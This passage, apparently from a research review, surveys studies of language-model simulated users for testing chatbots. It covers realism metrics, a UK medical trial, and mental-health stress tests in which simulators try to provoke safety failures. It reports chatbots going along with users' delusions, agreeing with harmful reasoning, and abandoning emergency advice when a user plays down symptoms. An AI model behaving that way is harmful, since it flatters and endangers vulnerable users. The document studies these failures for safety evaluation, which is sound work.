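The researchers built three simulators from Google's Gemini models. One had only written instructions, one also retrieved similar human conversations as examples, and one was fine-tuned on human conversations. For the test, the two simulators that used human data had access only to conversations with the good assistant. Each simulator had 300 conversations with each assistant.

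The simulator that had only instructions stayed polite and patient with the bad assistant. The other two became more frustrated and rejected more recommendations, as people had, even though neither simulator had examples of anyone dealing with that assistant. This is encouraging because it shows that a simulator can produce more of a behaviour than its examples contain when the situation calls for it. However, a classifier trained to tell real from simulated conversations identified nearly all the simulated ones, partly by their flawless grammar and predictable turn-taking.

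The test covers mild frustration, which is common with a bad shopping assistant. The participants were paid contractors who knew the system was an experimental prototype, so they had little reason to become hostile. A similar experiment could compare how people and simulators react when an assistant refuses a harmful request or overlooks a hint of distress.

### Realism across ordinary chatbot use

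In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied a wider range of subjects than customer service and shopping. They took about 1,000 real chatbot conversations on 16 subjects, from job applications to mental health, and had seven simulators attempt the same tasks. Real users wrote about 150 words per conversation. GPT-5.2 wrote 659 words when told only to be a human user, and 2,102 when given a persona suited to the task. The simulated users also tended to praise too much, express too much joy and reveal too much about themselves.

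UserLM-8b came closest to real users overall, though some of the conversations came from the collection it was trained on. But it was poor at reproducing how users' emotions varied with the subject. Real users expressed sadness more often when writing songs and poems than when thinking up brand names, and UserLM-8b largely did not reproduce this difference. Across subjects, the correlation between simulated and real emotions averaged 0.47 for UserLM-8b and 0.73 for GPT-5.2 with suitable personas. A developer interested in distressed users might therefore prefer GPT-5.2 with such personas, even though its word count is less realistic.

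The real conversations, however, probably include few hostile or confused users. Liu and colleagues drew them from two public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-1M. They used only the part of WildChat labelled non-toxic, and from both collections they selected conversations with at least four turns on a single task. This excluded anyone who gave up after two confusing replies or kept changing the subject.

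### From conversations to 500 clusters

Comparing averages can miss differences in how behaviours combine. The method of Mehri and colleagues, which sorts conversations into clusters, compares whole patterns of behaviour instead. It works as follows:

1. A language model summarises the user's goal in each of 5,000 real coding conversations and 5,000 real writing conversations from WildChat. The simulator gets the same goals and talks to an assistant.
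2. Another model describes the user's behaviour in every real and simulated conversation. It covers how the user makes requests, responds to the assistant, gives background and communicates, and it also labels what each message does, such as giving information or rejecting a suggestion. It leaves out the topic.
3. An embedding model turns each description into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar lists. A standard technique then compresses the lists while keeping 90% of their variation.
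4. For each task, a clustering algorithm sorts the real and simulated conversations together into 500 groups. The share of real conversations in cluster c is P(c), and the share of simulated ones is Q(c).

Forward KL divergence, the sum of P(c) × log(P(c)/Q(c)), is high when the simulator misses behaviour that real users show. Backward KL swaps the two distributions:

Σ Q(c) × log(Q(c)/P(c)).

Backward KL is high when the simulator often shows behaviour that is rare in real users. Suppose that a cluster of terse commands contains 2% of real conversations and 0.5% of simulated ones. It adds 0.02 × ln 4 ≈ 0.028 to forward KL and subtracts about 0.007 from backward KL. A cluster of effusive thanks with the shares reversed adds about 0.028 to backward KL and subtracts about 0.007 from forward KL.

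Mehri and colleagues tested whether the clusters were meaningful by showing 15 people sets of three descriptions, two from the same cluster and one from another. The participants picked the odd one out 87% of the time.

All 24 simulators differed greatly from real users. On coding, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest forward KL at 0.260 and GPT-5.4 was next at 0.261, while two samples of real users differed by only 0.025. Both models scored 0.482 on writing. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced problem-solving behaviour such as rejecting a proposed solution or asking for an alternative, but it missed terse, businesslike commands and added greetings, thanks and enthusiasm.

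Some of the gap may come from a difference in assistants. The real users had talked to ChatGPT, while the simulated ones talked to a Qwen model, and people adapt to the assistant they are using. The 0.025 between two samples of real users doesn't include this difference, so even a perfect simulator might not score that low in this setup.

A simple classifier could tell real from simulated descriptions 91% to 99.6% of the time, depending on the simulator and the task. Because the two are so easy to separate, importance weights estimated from a classifier would be of little use for correcting whole conversations.

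### Combining two simulators

Mehri and colleagues also tried choosing at random between two simulators for each conversation. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered forward KL on coding from 0.260 to 0.236, about a tenth of the way to the score for real users.

Mixing the two simulators helps when they miss different behaviours, but it can't supply a behaviour that both lack. If only one of them ever shows a behaviour, the mixture still shows it half as often as that simulator does. Halving Q(c) adds only ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the logarithm for that cluster, whereas a Q(c) of zero would make it infinite without smoothing.

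Many simulators have the same gaps. Of 552 comparisons between pairs of simulators, 30% had a Jensen–Shannon divergence below 0.10, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to about 0.69. Models from the same family were usually the most alike. Combining two similar simulators, Gemma 4 31B and Claude Haiku 4.5, gave a worse result on coding than using Gemma alone. A developer who tests an assistant on several simulators from one family is therefore mostly repeating the same test.

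### Conflicting rankings of realism

Seven simulators appear in both Zhou and colleagues' study and Mehri and colleagues' study. The two rankings are almost the reverse of each other:

| Simulator | Zhou and colleagues' index (higher is better) | Mehri and colleagues' forward KL on coding (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 67.8 | 0.358 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.6 | 0.471 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.2 | 0.438 |
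| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.4 | 0.355 |
| UserLM-8b | 62.0 | 0.328 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.7 | 0.260 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 46.9 | 0.268 |

The reversal may be partly due to chance, because there are only seven models and most of their index scores are close together. The tasks also differ a lot. A τ-bench customer has to follow detailed instructions, which is hard for a small model like HumanLM-opinion, while a WildChat user has only a general goal. Even so, a developer can't assume that a simulator that did well in one comparison will be realistic elsewhere.

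This also makes it hard to predict how newer models will do. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are the most recent models in these studies, and developers have since released stronger ones. Mehri and colleagues found that these two had the smallest gaps among the general-purpose models. But Zhou and colleagues scored the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found a reliable link between general ability and realism only among OpenAI's GPT models. Assistant training may be part of the problem. Mehri and colleagues found that a small Qwen model was closer to real users on writing before that training than after it, with a forward KL of 0.554 against 0.597.

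### The effect of five missing conversations in 5,000

In the earlier example, five of the 5,000 real users were distressed (P(c) = 0.001), and they formed a separate cluster that contained no simulated users. This cluster's effect on forward KL depends on where the method adds its smoothing constant, 1/500 = 0.002.

If the constant is added to the counts, the cluster has 5.002 real conversations and 0.002 simulated ones. The ratio is about 2,500 and its natural logarithm is 7.8, so the cluster adds 0.001 × 7.8 ≈ 0.008 to forward KL. That is about a third of the 0.025 difference between two samples of real coding users.

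The true effect is probably even smaller, because the published figures suggest that the constant is added to the shares instead. One simulator has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.66 on writing, close to the maximum, so its clusters hardly overlap with those of real users. Without heavy smoothing, its forward KL would be well above 2, but the reported value is 0.63. Adding 0.002 to the shares and rescaling them gives the distressed cluster a share of 0.0015 among real users and 0.001 among simulated ones, so it adds only 0.0015 × ln 1.5 ≈ 0.0006 to the forward KL.

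A single missing behaviour would add 0.025 only if it occurred in about 0.3% of real conversations when the constant is added to the counts, or about 2% when it is added to the shares. Many behaviours that matter for safety are rarer than that.

Five distressed users might not get their own cluster either, because 10,000 conversations in 500 clusters average 20 per cluster. If the five are grouped with users who are terse but not distressed, and the simulator reproduces terse users well, the score will show no gap. The descriptions make this more likely because they leave out the topic, so a hint of self-harm and a complaint about an exam could look much the same. Mehri and colleagues found that their ranking of simulators barely changed whether they used 50 clusters or 2,000. This is reassuring about common behaviour but suggests that rare behaviour has little influence on the ranking.

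Zhou and colleagues' index is more sensitive to some missing behaviours. Its score for reactions to errors combines three features: emotional language, accusations and changes of approach. A simulator that never made an accusation would get zero for that feature, which would lower this score by 33 points and the index by 5.6 points, however rarely people made accusations. But the index covers only a fixed list of features, which doesn't include hints of distress, false memories or hidden harmful purposes. A simulator that produced one mild accusation per thousand messages could also get the same credit as one that produced a threat.

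The results can still be used as indirect evidence about rare behaviour. If hostility and distress are the far ends of the same scales on which simulators are too pleasant, simulated users should underrepresent them even more than ordinary frustration. For example, if irritability follows a bell curve and simulated users are on average one standard deviation milder than real ones, they would be 7 times less likely to pass a threshold that 16% of real users exceed, and 43 times less likely to pass one that 0.13% exceed.

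This reasoning is plausible for anger at an unhelpful assistant, which seems to vary by degree. It is weaker for a suicidal person or someone planning a crime, who may differ from other users in their goals as well as their temperament. The comparisons include almost no data on such people. The participants played customers or shoppers, Liu and colleagues left out the WildChat conversations labelled toxic, and Mehri and colleagues used coding and writing tasks. The simulators in each study had ordinary goals, so the results don't show how well the same models would play a hostile or suicidal user if a developer asked them to.

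## Trials with confused and vulnerable users

People who ask a chatbot about their health often don't know which of their symptoms matter, and a misunderstanding can do serious harm. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested chatbots with such people, using 1,298 adults in the UK. The University of Oxford (2026) announced the trial under the title *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*.

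In a trial by Bean and colleagues, three doctors wrote ten scenarios about common illnesses and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider. Participants imagined themselves in a scenario, then chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice. The researchers randomly assigned them to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to use whatever they would use at home, which was usually a search engine or a trusted health website. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

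The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, running ten conversations for each combination of scenario and chatbot. They gave GPT-4o the scenario, told it that the patient had no medical knowledge, and asked it to use everyday language and not to invent symptoms.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
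| Simulated patients using the chatbots | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the chatbots | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot were worse than the control group at naming conditions and about as good at choosing care. A developer who tested only with simulated patients would have had a much better impression of the chatbots. The people and the simulated patients worked from the same ten scenarios, so reweighting the scenarios wouldn't close the gap between their results.

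The simulated patients also varied far too little, so running the simulator ten times was close to asking one patient ten times. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten chose the right level of care or all ten missed it. If half of all patients would choose correctly in a scenario, ten patients would all get the same result only 0.2% of the time.

A simulator with the wrong averages could still be useful if it showed which scenarios people find hard. Bean and colleagues checked this by comparing simulated and human scores on each scenario. For the level of care, the regression slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, but the margins of error were about as large as the slopes. A slope of 0.33 means that people did 33 percentage points better on scenarios that simulated patients always got right than on scenarios that simulated patients always got wrong. For naming conditions, the slopes were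 between −0.17 and −0.01, so the simulated scores did not help predict where people would fail.

### Errors that the simulated patients seem to have avoided

When given the full scenario, the three chatbots named a relevant condition 91% to 99% of the time. In conversations with people, they did so only 66% to 73% of the time, and fewer than 34.5% of people put a relevant condition in their final answer. On average, the drop from what the chatbots named in conversation to what people answered was larger than the drop from the full-scenario results to the conversations.

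Bean and colleagues read 30 of the human transcripts to find out why. In 16, the first message left out information the chatbot needed, and in nine of those the user never added more symptoms. Several people mainly asked closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which narrowed what the chatbot was likely to discuss. One person seems to have held back details to test the chatbot.

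People also had trouble choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they did little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Two participants apparently relied on how human or how confident the chatbot seemed. Inconsistent advice made choosing harder. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

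The transcript analysis covers only people, so we can only infer from the scores what the simulated patients did differently. The simulated patients chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbots did alone, which suggests that they passed on the important symptoms and accepted the advice. When identifying conditions, they lost just over a third of the answers that the chatbots got right alone, while people lost almost two thirds. The simulated patients therefore probably left out symptoms that seemed unimportant, and failed to recognise the right suggestion, much less often than people did. Telling a language model that it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove what it knows about which symptoms matter.

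The trial has its own limits. The participants were acting out scenarios about common conditions and weren't in pain or afraid. Real patients may be worse at describing symptoms under stress, but they can also notice things about their own bodies that no written scenario contains. The chatbots date from 2024. A newer one that asked better questions might recover much of the missing information, but it would still have to get people to act on its answer.

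### Thirty psychiatric profiles

Nobody could ethically repeat the Oxford trial with people in a psychotic episode, so studies of psychiatric risk have relied on simulated users. For one of these studies, called SIM-VAIL, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, combined five vulnerabilities with six intents. The vulnerabilities were depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive–compulsive disorder and insecure attachment. The intents were:

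- getting a belief confirmed
- getting permission or help for a risky action
- seeking reassurance that allows the user to avoid something
- becoming dependent on the chatbot
- playing down symptoms
- glorifying an extreme state of mind.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played each of the 30 profiles in three conversations with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations of up to ten turns. It was instructed to stay in character while trying to bring about a safety failure. Another Claude model scored each conversation from 1 (no concern) to 10 (clearly harmful).

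Scores were highest with users prone to psychosis or mania and lowest with obsessive–compulsive users, and the chatbots' behaviour generally became more concerning as conversations went on. When the researchers gave the same six intents to a psychologically healthy simulated adult, the scores were significantly lower. A developer who reweights a dataset by these intents alone would treat the healthy adult and the manic one alike, although they present quite different risks.

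Results like these depend on the simulated user's exact words. When Weilnhammer and colleagues replaced one user message with a calmer version, the chatbot's next reply became much less concerning. The choice of simulator may also matter. With GPT-5 as both simulated user and judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average score rose from 1.02 to 1.9. That was still below the next-best chatbot's original score of 3.02, so the finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the safest of the nine seems fairly robust, but its absolute level of risk is less certain.

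To validate the simulations, 27 doctors in the UK and the US rated 375 exchanges, each with one user message and one reply. They rated from 1 to 5 whether a real person might send such a message to a chatbot. The average was 4.15, and 1% of the ratings were "clearly artificial". Microsoft AI, which employs one of the lead researchers and develops its own chatbot, paid for this part of the study.

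These ratings are good evidence that individual messages were plausible, but weaker evidence about whole conversations, because a doctor who sees one exchange can't tell whether a patient confides too quickly or gives in too easily. The doctors also didn't rate any real messages for comparison. Only ten of the 27 doctors gave a specialty, and none of those ten was a psychiatrist.

The doctors agreed only moderately about how concerning the replies were. The correlation between two doctors rating the same exchange was 0.41, compared with 0.49 between a doctor and the automated judge. The judge was thus about as reliable as another doctor, which is a low standard here. A psychiatrist on the research team scored a third of the conversations in full and agreed with the judge more closely (coefficient 0.73).

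Weilnhammer and colleagues say that the profiles are "not empirically calibrated digital twins of real patients". They designed the profiles to put chatbots under stress, and gave all 30 equal shares regardless of how common such users are in real traffic. They still call the results a "risk floor", arguing that real patients are more varied than the profiles. That is reasonable if it means that there are more kinds of failure than they found. But greater variety doesn't imply that real conversations go wrong at least as often as simulated ones, because most real users aren't trying to make the chatbot fail.

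### The same distress with and without a delusion

Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delusion*, collected 40 published accounts of people whose delusions had developed or deepened while they used a chatbot. They then had a language model recombine features of these cases into 30 personas. Some personas believed they were in a relationship with the chatbot, some that it was conscious, and some that they had a divine mission.

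Each conversation lasted 16 turns, in which the user moved from casual chat through mild and moderate distress to hints of self-harm, suicide or violence. Every persona went through this twice, once with the delusion and once without it. Comparing the two versions shows how the delusion affects the chatbot's replies when the level of distress is meant to be the same.

In the last phase, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, directed users towards professional or social support in 37.2% of its replies to distressed users without a delusion, but in only 8.3% when a delusion was present. Three larger or stronger models, GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.3-70B, intervened more often when there was a delusion. However, Llama-3.3-70B also went along with the delusion to some extent in 41% of its replies, compared with under 5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

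The weaker models did notice the distress. When the researchers told them to assess it before replying, they rated it as moderate, the highest level available, almost as often with a delusion as without, but then failed to act on it. A dataset labelled only by distress would put both versions in the same category, so a developer could add many distressed users without adding any of the kind that OLMo handles worst. Aquilina and colleagues suggest using their matched conversations as training data for this reason.

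Two of the researchers, both with doctoral training in clinical psychology, read individual simulated messages without the rest of the conversation and judged the level of distress and whether there was a delusion. Their agreement with the intended labels, corrected for chance, was 0.81 for distress and 0.57 for delusion. If half the messages were meant to be delusional and the raters labelled half of all messages delusional, 0.57 would mean that they differed from the intended label on about one message in five. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the one for distress gives partial credit for near misses, such as calling moderate distress mild.

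The lower figure may mean that the simulator failed to express some of the delusions, or that a single message isn't enough to tell a delusional attachment to a chatbot from ordinary fondness. The higher figure may also indicate a problem. If a rater can judge someone's level of distress from one message out of context, the simulated users may be stating it more plainly than real people do. Aquilina and colleagues acknowledge that the messages are stylised compared with real chat logs.

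After the chatbot gave a harmful reply, several closed models often stopped playing the user and commented on the reply, so the researchers used an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, as the simulator. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all 30 SIM-VAIL profiles without special prompting, but none of these simulated users asked directly for instructions on self-harm or violence.

Basing simulated users on documented cases helps with coverage, because each case shows that someone has behaved that way. The cases can't show how common the behaviour is, because they come from news reports, court documents and medical case reports, which describe people for whom something went badly wrong.

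### Patients who play down an emergency

Some patients describe a dangerous symptom and then talk themselves out of worrying about it. People in all four groups of the Oxford trial tended to underestimate how urgent their scenario was. In *SIM-UT*, Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) designed simulated users to mention a dangerous symptom and then dismiss it, and tested them on three WhatsApp health chatbots. The chatbots support people with hearing problems in South Africa, women with diabetes in Kenya and people with breathing problems in India.

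Language models play unrealistically cooperative users by default, so the researchers wrote resistance into the scenarios. Local experts compared the personas' phrasing and circumstances with samples of past conversations and asked for changes until they judged the simulated conversations representative. The simulated users mixed languages, misspelled the names of their medicines or knew a pill only by its colour and shape.

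In one test, a woman who was 32 weeks pregnant reported that her baby was moving less, and the chatbot correctly treated this as an emergency. When she replied that she had felt a couple of small movements earlier and that babies sleep a lot, the chatbot agreed that this could be normal. Another chatbot told a parent that a child with signs of meningitis might just be getting over an ear infection. Neither user had given any new medical information that justified the change.

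At first, the Kenyan chatbot kept to its emergency advice in only two of nine scenarios where the user played down the symptoms. After several rounds of changes, it did so in all nine. Some of the failures came from the software around the language model, not from the model's judgement. This software ended a conversation when the user said thanks, even if an emergency was unresolved. In another case, a message about voices telling a mother to harm her baby reached a menu instead of the chatbot or a nurse.

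These are useful discoveries, and a tester asking single questions would have missed most of them. The improvement is harder to interpret because Mittal and colleagues made their changes in response to the same scenarios, so a perfect score on them doesn't show how the chatbot would handle an excuse that nobody had written down. A fault in the early Kenyan rounds also let information leak from one simulated user to the next. In the meningitis case, the revised chatbot stopped reassuring the parent but still never recommended anything more urgent than seeing a clinic or pharmacy soon. UserTrace, which develops SIM-UT, wrote the paper with the chatbots' operators.

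The study shows that the chatbots could fail in this way when simulated patients behaved in ways that local experts recognised. It does not estimate how many real patients argue with emergency advice, or how many would stop after the first attempt, where the simulated patients kept going.

### What clinicians can tell from a transcript

A clinician who reads simulated messages can judge whether each one is believable and whether it shows the intended condition. This can reveal behaviour that real patients wouldn't show, but not real behaviour that the simulator leaves out. If a simulator produced only patients who openly announce their despair, the doctors in SIM-VAIL might give every message the top rating, because some real patients talk like that.

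Mixing real messages with simulated ones gives the ratings a baseline. In *Remembering Is Not Enough*, Min, Chandra and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from chat histories donated by 22 people. Three reviewers judged whether messages fitted a given persona, without knowing that half of the messages were real. They accepted 88.0% of the real messages and 87.9% of the simulated ones. With 300 judgements, the study could easily have missed a true difference of about seven percentage points.

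The result applies mainly to everyday conversation. Min and colleagues wrote scripts for the suicidal, self-harm and anxiety crises and had the simulator adapt them to each persona's style, so they had no real crisis to compare with the simulated one. They also chose how often users would recover, get stuck or pretend to be fine, and they warn that these proportions shouldn't be read as real frequencies. They created 1,584 personas by varying tone and health literacy, but the life histories came from the same 22 people.

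In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 mental-health professionals and trainees to talk to a simulated patient, which reveals more than reading its messages. Their simulator represents a patient as a network of thoughts, feelings, behaviours and outside events that affect one another. For instance, anxiety might lead a patient to avoid talking about problems, which increases isolation and then anxiety. A second model reconstructs the network from the finished conversation, and training favours conversations that yield accurate reconstructions.

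Each participant described a patient with a condition they said they knew how to treat, then interviewed four simulated versions of that patient for 15 minutes each, without knowing which simulator was which. SimAI had the highest average score for authenticity, 4.60 out of 5, and participants praised its short, exhausted answers, such as "Numb". But it scored 3.87 for staying in role consistently, compared with 4.47 for the best of the others. The SimAI team suggest it may have scored lower because its behaviour varies more. If so, a developer who picks the simulator with the most consistent patients could end up with a narrower range of behaviour.

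A simulator that seems realistic to professionals may not reproduce the processes behind real patients' behaviour. Professionals compare it with the patients they have met, who may differ from people who confide in a chatbot and never see a clinician.

### Experts who play the patient

In another kind of check, a psychologist plays the vulnerable user and can react to anything the assistant says. If the assistant fails in the same way with the psychologist and with a simulated user, the failure is unlikely to be caused by quirks in the simulator's writing.

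Li and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with 42 simulated users, using an evaluation method that Nicholls and colleagues had developed with psychologists playing the users. They report that the simulated users brought out failures like those the psychologists had found, including inappropriate advice and excessive agreement with harmful reasoning. The comparison was qualitative, so it doesn't show whether the two methods find these failures equally often.

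Experts make less realistic patients when they know the diagnosis. A doctor playing someone with meningitis knows that a stiff neck matters and would have to leave it out deliberately, whereas participants in the Oxford trial left out important symptoms unintentionally. Role-play by experts is therefore more convincing for a recognised pattern, such as a patient seeking agreement with a delusion, than for ordinary confusion. Experts and simulators may also share the same textbook picture of an illness, in which case agreement between them would be weaker evidence of realism than it seems.

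Members of the public can also play patients, as they did in the Oxford trial. They bring real misunderstandings to the conversation, but the method works best for conditions that a short text can describe. It works less well for delusions, such as belief in a divine mission, because reading about a delusion doesn't make a participant reason like someone who has it.

### Why outcomes with real patients are scarce

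Only studies of real users can show how often vulnerable people get bad advice, whether they follow it and what happens to them afterwards. The Oxford trial measured people's decisions, which the simulations did not, but nobody's health depended on those decisions. Aquilina and colleagues say that a prospective study under clinical supervision would be needed to find out whether a chatbot's replies worsen psychosis. In the University of Oxford announcement, Adam Mahdi, the Oxford trial's senior author, compared testing with real users to the clinical trials required for new medicines.

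The main ethical obstacle to these trials is the risk that an untested assistant could harm the people who take part, which is also what makes simulation attractive. Bean and colleagues used written scenarios to limit such risks, and Min and colleagues give the same reason for simulating crises.

Consent is a problem too, since someone in acute psychosis or mania may be unable to weigh the risks of taking part. Researchers who saw a participant in immediate danger would also have to step in, which would cut short the conversation they wanted to study. If they only read the transcripts later, they might learn of an emergency too late to help. The transcripts would contain very private information, and removing names doesn't always prevent someone from recognising the writer.

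Bean and colleagues propose moving in stages, starting with written scenarios and allowing more realistic conditions only once an assistant does well on them. Drug trials similarly expose a few volunteers before many patients. Staging would make trials with vulnerable people easier to justify, but the rarest failures would remain hard to find. Even if 600 patients used an assistant without a serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.5% (the 95% confidence limit given by the rule of three).

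## Tests of simulators built to produce difficult users

Researchers can rarely recruit people in a crisis, and language models seldom play difficult users unless made to. Several groups have therefore built simulators to produce difficult users. Some follow scripts for particular kinds of bad behaviour, some come from an automated search for variety, and others copy the habits of real users.

### Searching for unusual people

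Paglieri and colleagues put coverage before frequency matching. They also consider cases with no frequencies to match, such as when a developer wants to know how people will react to a technology that doesn't exist yet. Simply asking a language model for diverse personas mostly produced people with stereotypical opinions.

They therefore wrote a program that generates personas and had another system improve it:

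1. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a questionnaire about some situation, usually with two or three axes along which people might differ.
2. The persona generator, a program that calls a language model, places 25 people along these axes and then writes a description of each.
3. A language model answers the questionnaire as each person. Averaging the answers along each axis gives that person a position in a space of possible attitudes.
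4. Six measures score how well the 25 positions fill the space. One of them, coverage, scatters 10,000 random points and counts the share that land within a fixed distance of some persona. Another finds the largest empty region.
5. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite code, changes the generator, keeps the best versions and repeats the process for 500 rounds.

On ten questionnaires that the search hadn't used, the best generator covered 82% of the space, compared with 73% for the best alternative. Paglieri and colleagues then compared 100 of its personas with 1,000 real people who had taken a standard personality test. The generator's personas covered 62.9% of the range of real answers, and 98% of them fell within that range. Personas based on US demographic statistics covered 51.5%. The generator also matched the frequencies of real answers better than the alternatives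 did, because they bunched their personas around agreeable, typical people. But real people put through the same procedure covered 91.1%, so the generator missed about a third of the variety that a sample of people would have supplied.

The variety carried over to some behaviour outside questionnaires. In a role-played car accident, personas from older methods stayed polite to a distracted driver who had badly damaged their car, while some of the new personas got angry. In a test of two imaginary products, simulated customers from the new generator found 77% and 79% of the known problems, while those from a strong model prompted for diversity found 74% for both products. The list of known problems pooled what all the methods had found, so it left out any problem that every method missed.

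### Resampling to real frequencies

Paglieri and colleagues claim that developers can later resample a simulated population to match any target frequencies. This works only if the simulated population includes every type of person in the target population, and their best generator doesn't cover the full range of answers to even one personality test. A developer would also have to know the target frequencies, and each simulated person would have to behave like real people of the same type.

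Developers can sometimes estimate from logs how common each type of user is. In *UserSWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding assistants, simulated users describe a bug clearly or vaguely and suggest a correct cause, a mistaken one or none. The designers invented these types and used real coding sessions, including 13,530 in which the code changed, to decide how often each should appear.

This works for vague bug reports, which are common and easy to recognise. A type of user with a true share of 0.1% would appear about 14 times in 13,530 sessions, which is only enough to place the share between about 0.06% and 0.17%. A type that makes up one session in 100,000 would probably not appear at all. Someone also has to recognise each type in the logs, and a hostile user who hides the purpose of a request well would be counted as an ordinary one. The personas of Paglieri and colleagues are also difficult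 to match to the logs, because their types are positions on a questionnaire that the logged users never filled in.

Resampling, like reweighting intents, does not change what each persona writes. So the claim holds for questionnaire answers, which the researchers could compare with real people's answers, but is much weaker for conversations. The generator is more useful for finding failures than for estimating how often they happen. The restricted random simulator's success with the physics tutor suggests that the generator may also be useful for training, where exact frequencies matter less.

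### Four kinds of uncooperative customer

A developer can pick a few kinds of difficult behaviour and build each one, instead of searching for variety. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, chose four from marketing research and real chatbot conversations. They started with a cooperative simulated customer and added a separate mechanism for each behaviour. The last column below shows how much of its usual success rate an assistant lost, averaged over five assistants and two sets of customer-service tasks.

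| Behaviour | How the simulator produces it | Average relative loss of success |
|---|---|---|
| Asks for an unavailable service | Adds three requests that the assistant's tools can't meet, such as a window seat | 12% |
| Goes off on tangents | Adds remarks based on a random persona's interests, and complains if the assistant ignores them | 29% |
| Gets impatient | Insults, threatens or hurries the assistant after failures and delays, with a probability that rises each time | 11% |
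| Sends incomplete messages | Reduces messages to fragments such as "Book train, 2", or cuts them off partway | 18% |

Some of the loss came from the test's limit of 30 steps per task. For example, one assistant's success rate on booking tasks fell from 48% with cooperative customers to 27% with customers who went off on tangents. With a limit of 50 steps, the rate fell from 48% to 35%. Impatient customers made all five assistants apologise far more often, which used up steps without solving the problem.

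Describing the difficult behaviours in the simulator's prompt lowered the assistant's success rate much less than using mechanisms built to produce them. When the prompt asked for both tangents and incomplete messages, GPT-4.1-mini's success rate as the assistant on booking tasks fell from 93.5% to 87.6%. With the purpose-built mechanisms, it fell from 92.7% to 76.1%. Nine annotators compared the two kinds of simulated customer and preferred the purpose-built ones about 70% of the time. They didn't compare either kind with real difficult customers, so this shows only which simulation seemed more realistic.

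Shim and colleagues also tested whether changing the mix of behaviours in training data helps. A small model trained on conversations with cooperative customers succeeded with 73.0% of customers who sent incomplete messages. Training on equal shares of the four difficult behaviours raised this to 78.4%, and increasing the share of incomplete messages raised it to 82.3%. The second change slightly reduced success with customers who were impatient or went off on tangents, so the average over all customers stayed at about 87%. Changing the mix therefore worked much as intended, but the test customers came from the same simulator as the training customers, so it remains unclear whether the model would do better with real people who send incomplete messages.

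The simulator also leaves out two kinds of behaviour that matter for safety. In every conversation the researchers kept, it gives all the information the task requires, even if it first sends half a sentence. They reran any conversation in which it didn't. This lets the assistant solve every task, but it excludes people who never mention the important fact, as happened repeatedly in the Oxford medical trial. Shim and colleagues excluded toxic content for ethical reasons, so their impatient customers are rude about bad service but never ask for help to hurt anyone.

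### Learning difficulty from real conversations

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) uses an automated search to evolve a program that writes personas, as Paglieri and colleagues did, but it scores each version by how closely the resulting conversations resemble human ones. For customer service, it used 495 of the conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected from people playing customers. Each persona is a set of instructions added to the simulator's prompt, for instance to answer only one question at a time or leave the order number out of the first message.

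The method reduces the user's side of each conversation to 19 numbers, such as words per message and the rate of polite phrases. A classifier estimates from these numbers how likely the conversation is to be human. A second score measures coverage by adding two averages:

- the distance from each real conversation to the nearest simulated one
- the distance from each simulated conversation to the nearest real one.

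The first average is large if the simulator misses something people do, and the second is large if it produces behaviour unlike anything in the real data. Paglieri and colleagues' search had no equivalent of the second average, because its measures reward covering the whole space, including any parts where no real people are found.

To compare the final simulator with people, the researchers calculated an overlap for each of the 19 features. If P(x) is the share of human conversations with value x and Q(x) is the simulated share, the overlap is

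Σ min(P(x), Q(x)),

which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no values in common. Averaged over all the features, the overlap with human behaviour was 79% for the evolved personas and 56% for the base simulator. Some features improved much more than others:

| Feature | People | Evolved personas | Base simulator | Overlap with people (evolved) | Overlap with people (base) |
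|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per message | 9.2 | 11.4 | 54.6 | 86% | 16% |
| Rate of polite phrases | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 69% | 40% |
| Rate of uncertainty | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 76% | 53% |
| Rate of emotional language | 0.008 | 0.012 | 0.100 | 92% | 72% |

The search normally started from terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity, but it did about as well when it started from politeness, patience and trust, so the improvement didn't come only from telling it to look for difficult people. Sixteen annotators judged the evolved customers to be human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the base simulator's customers.

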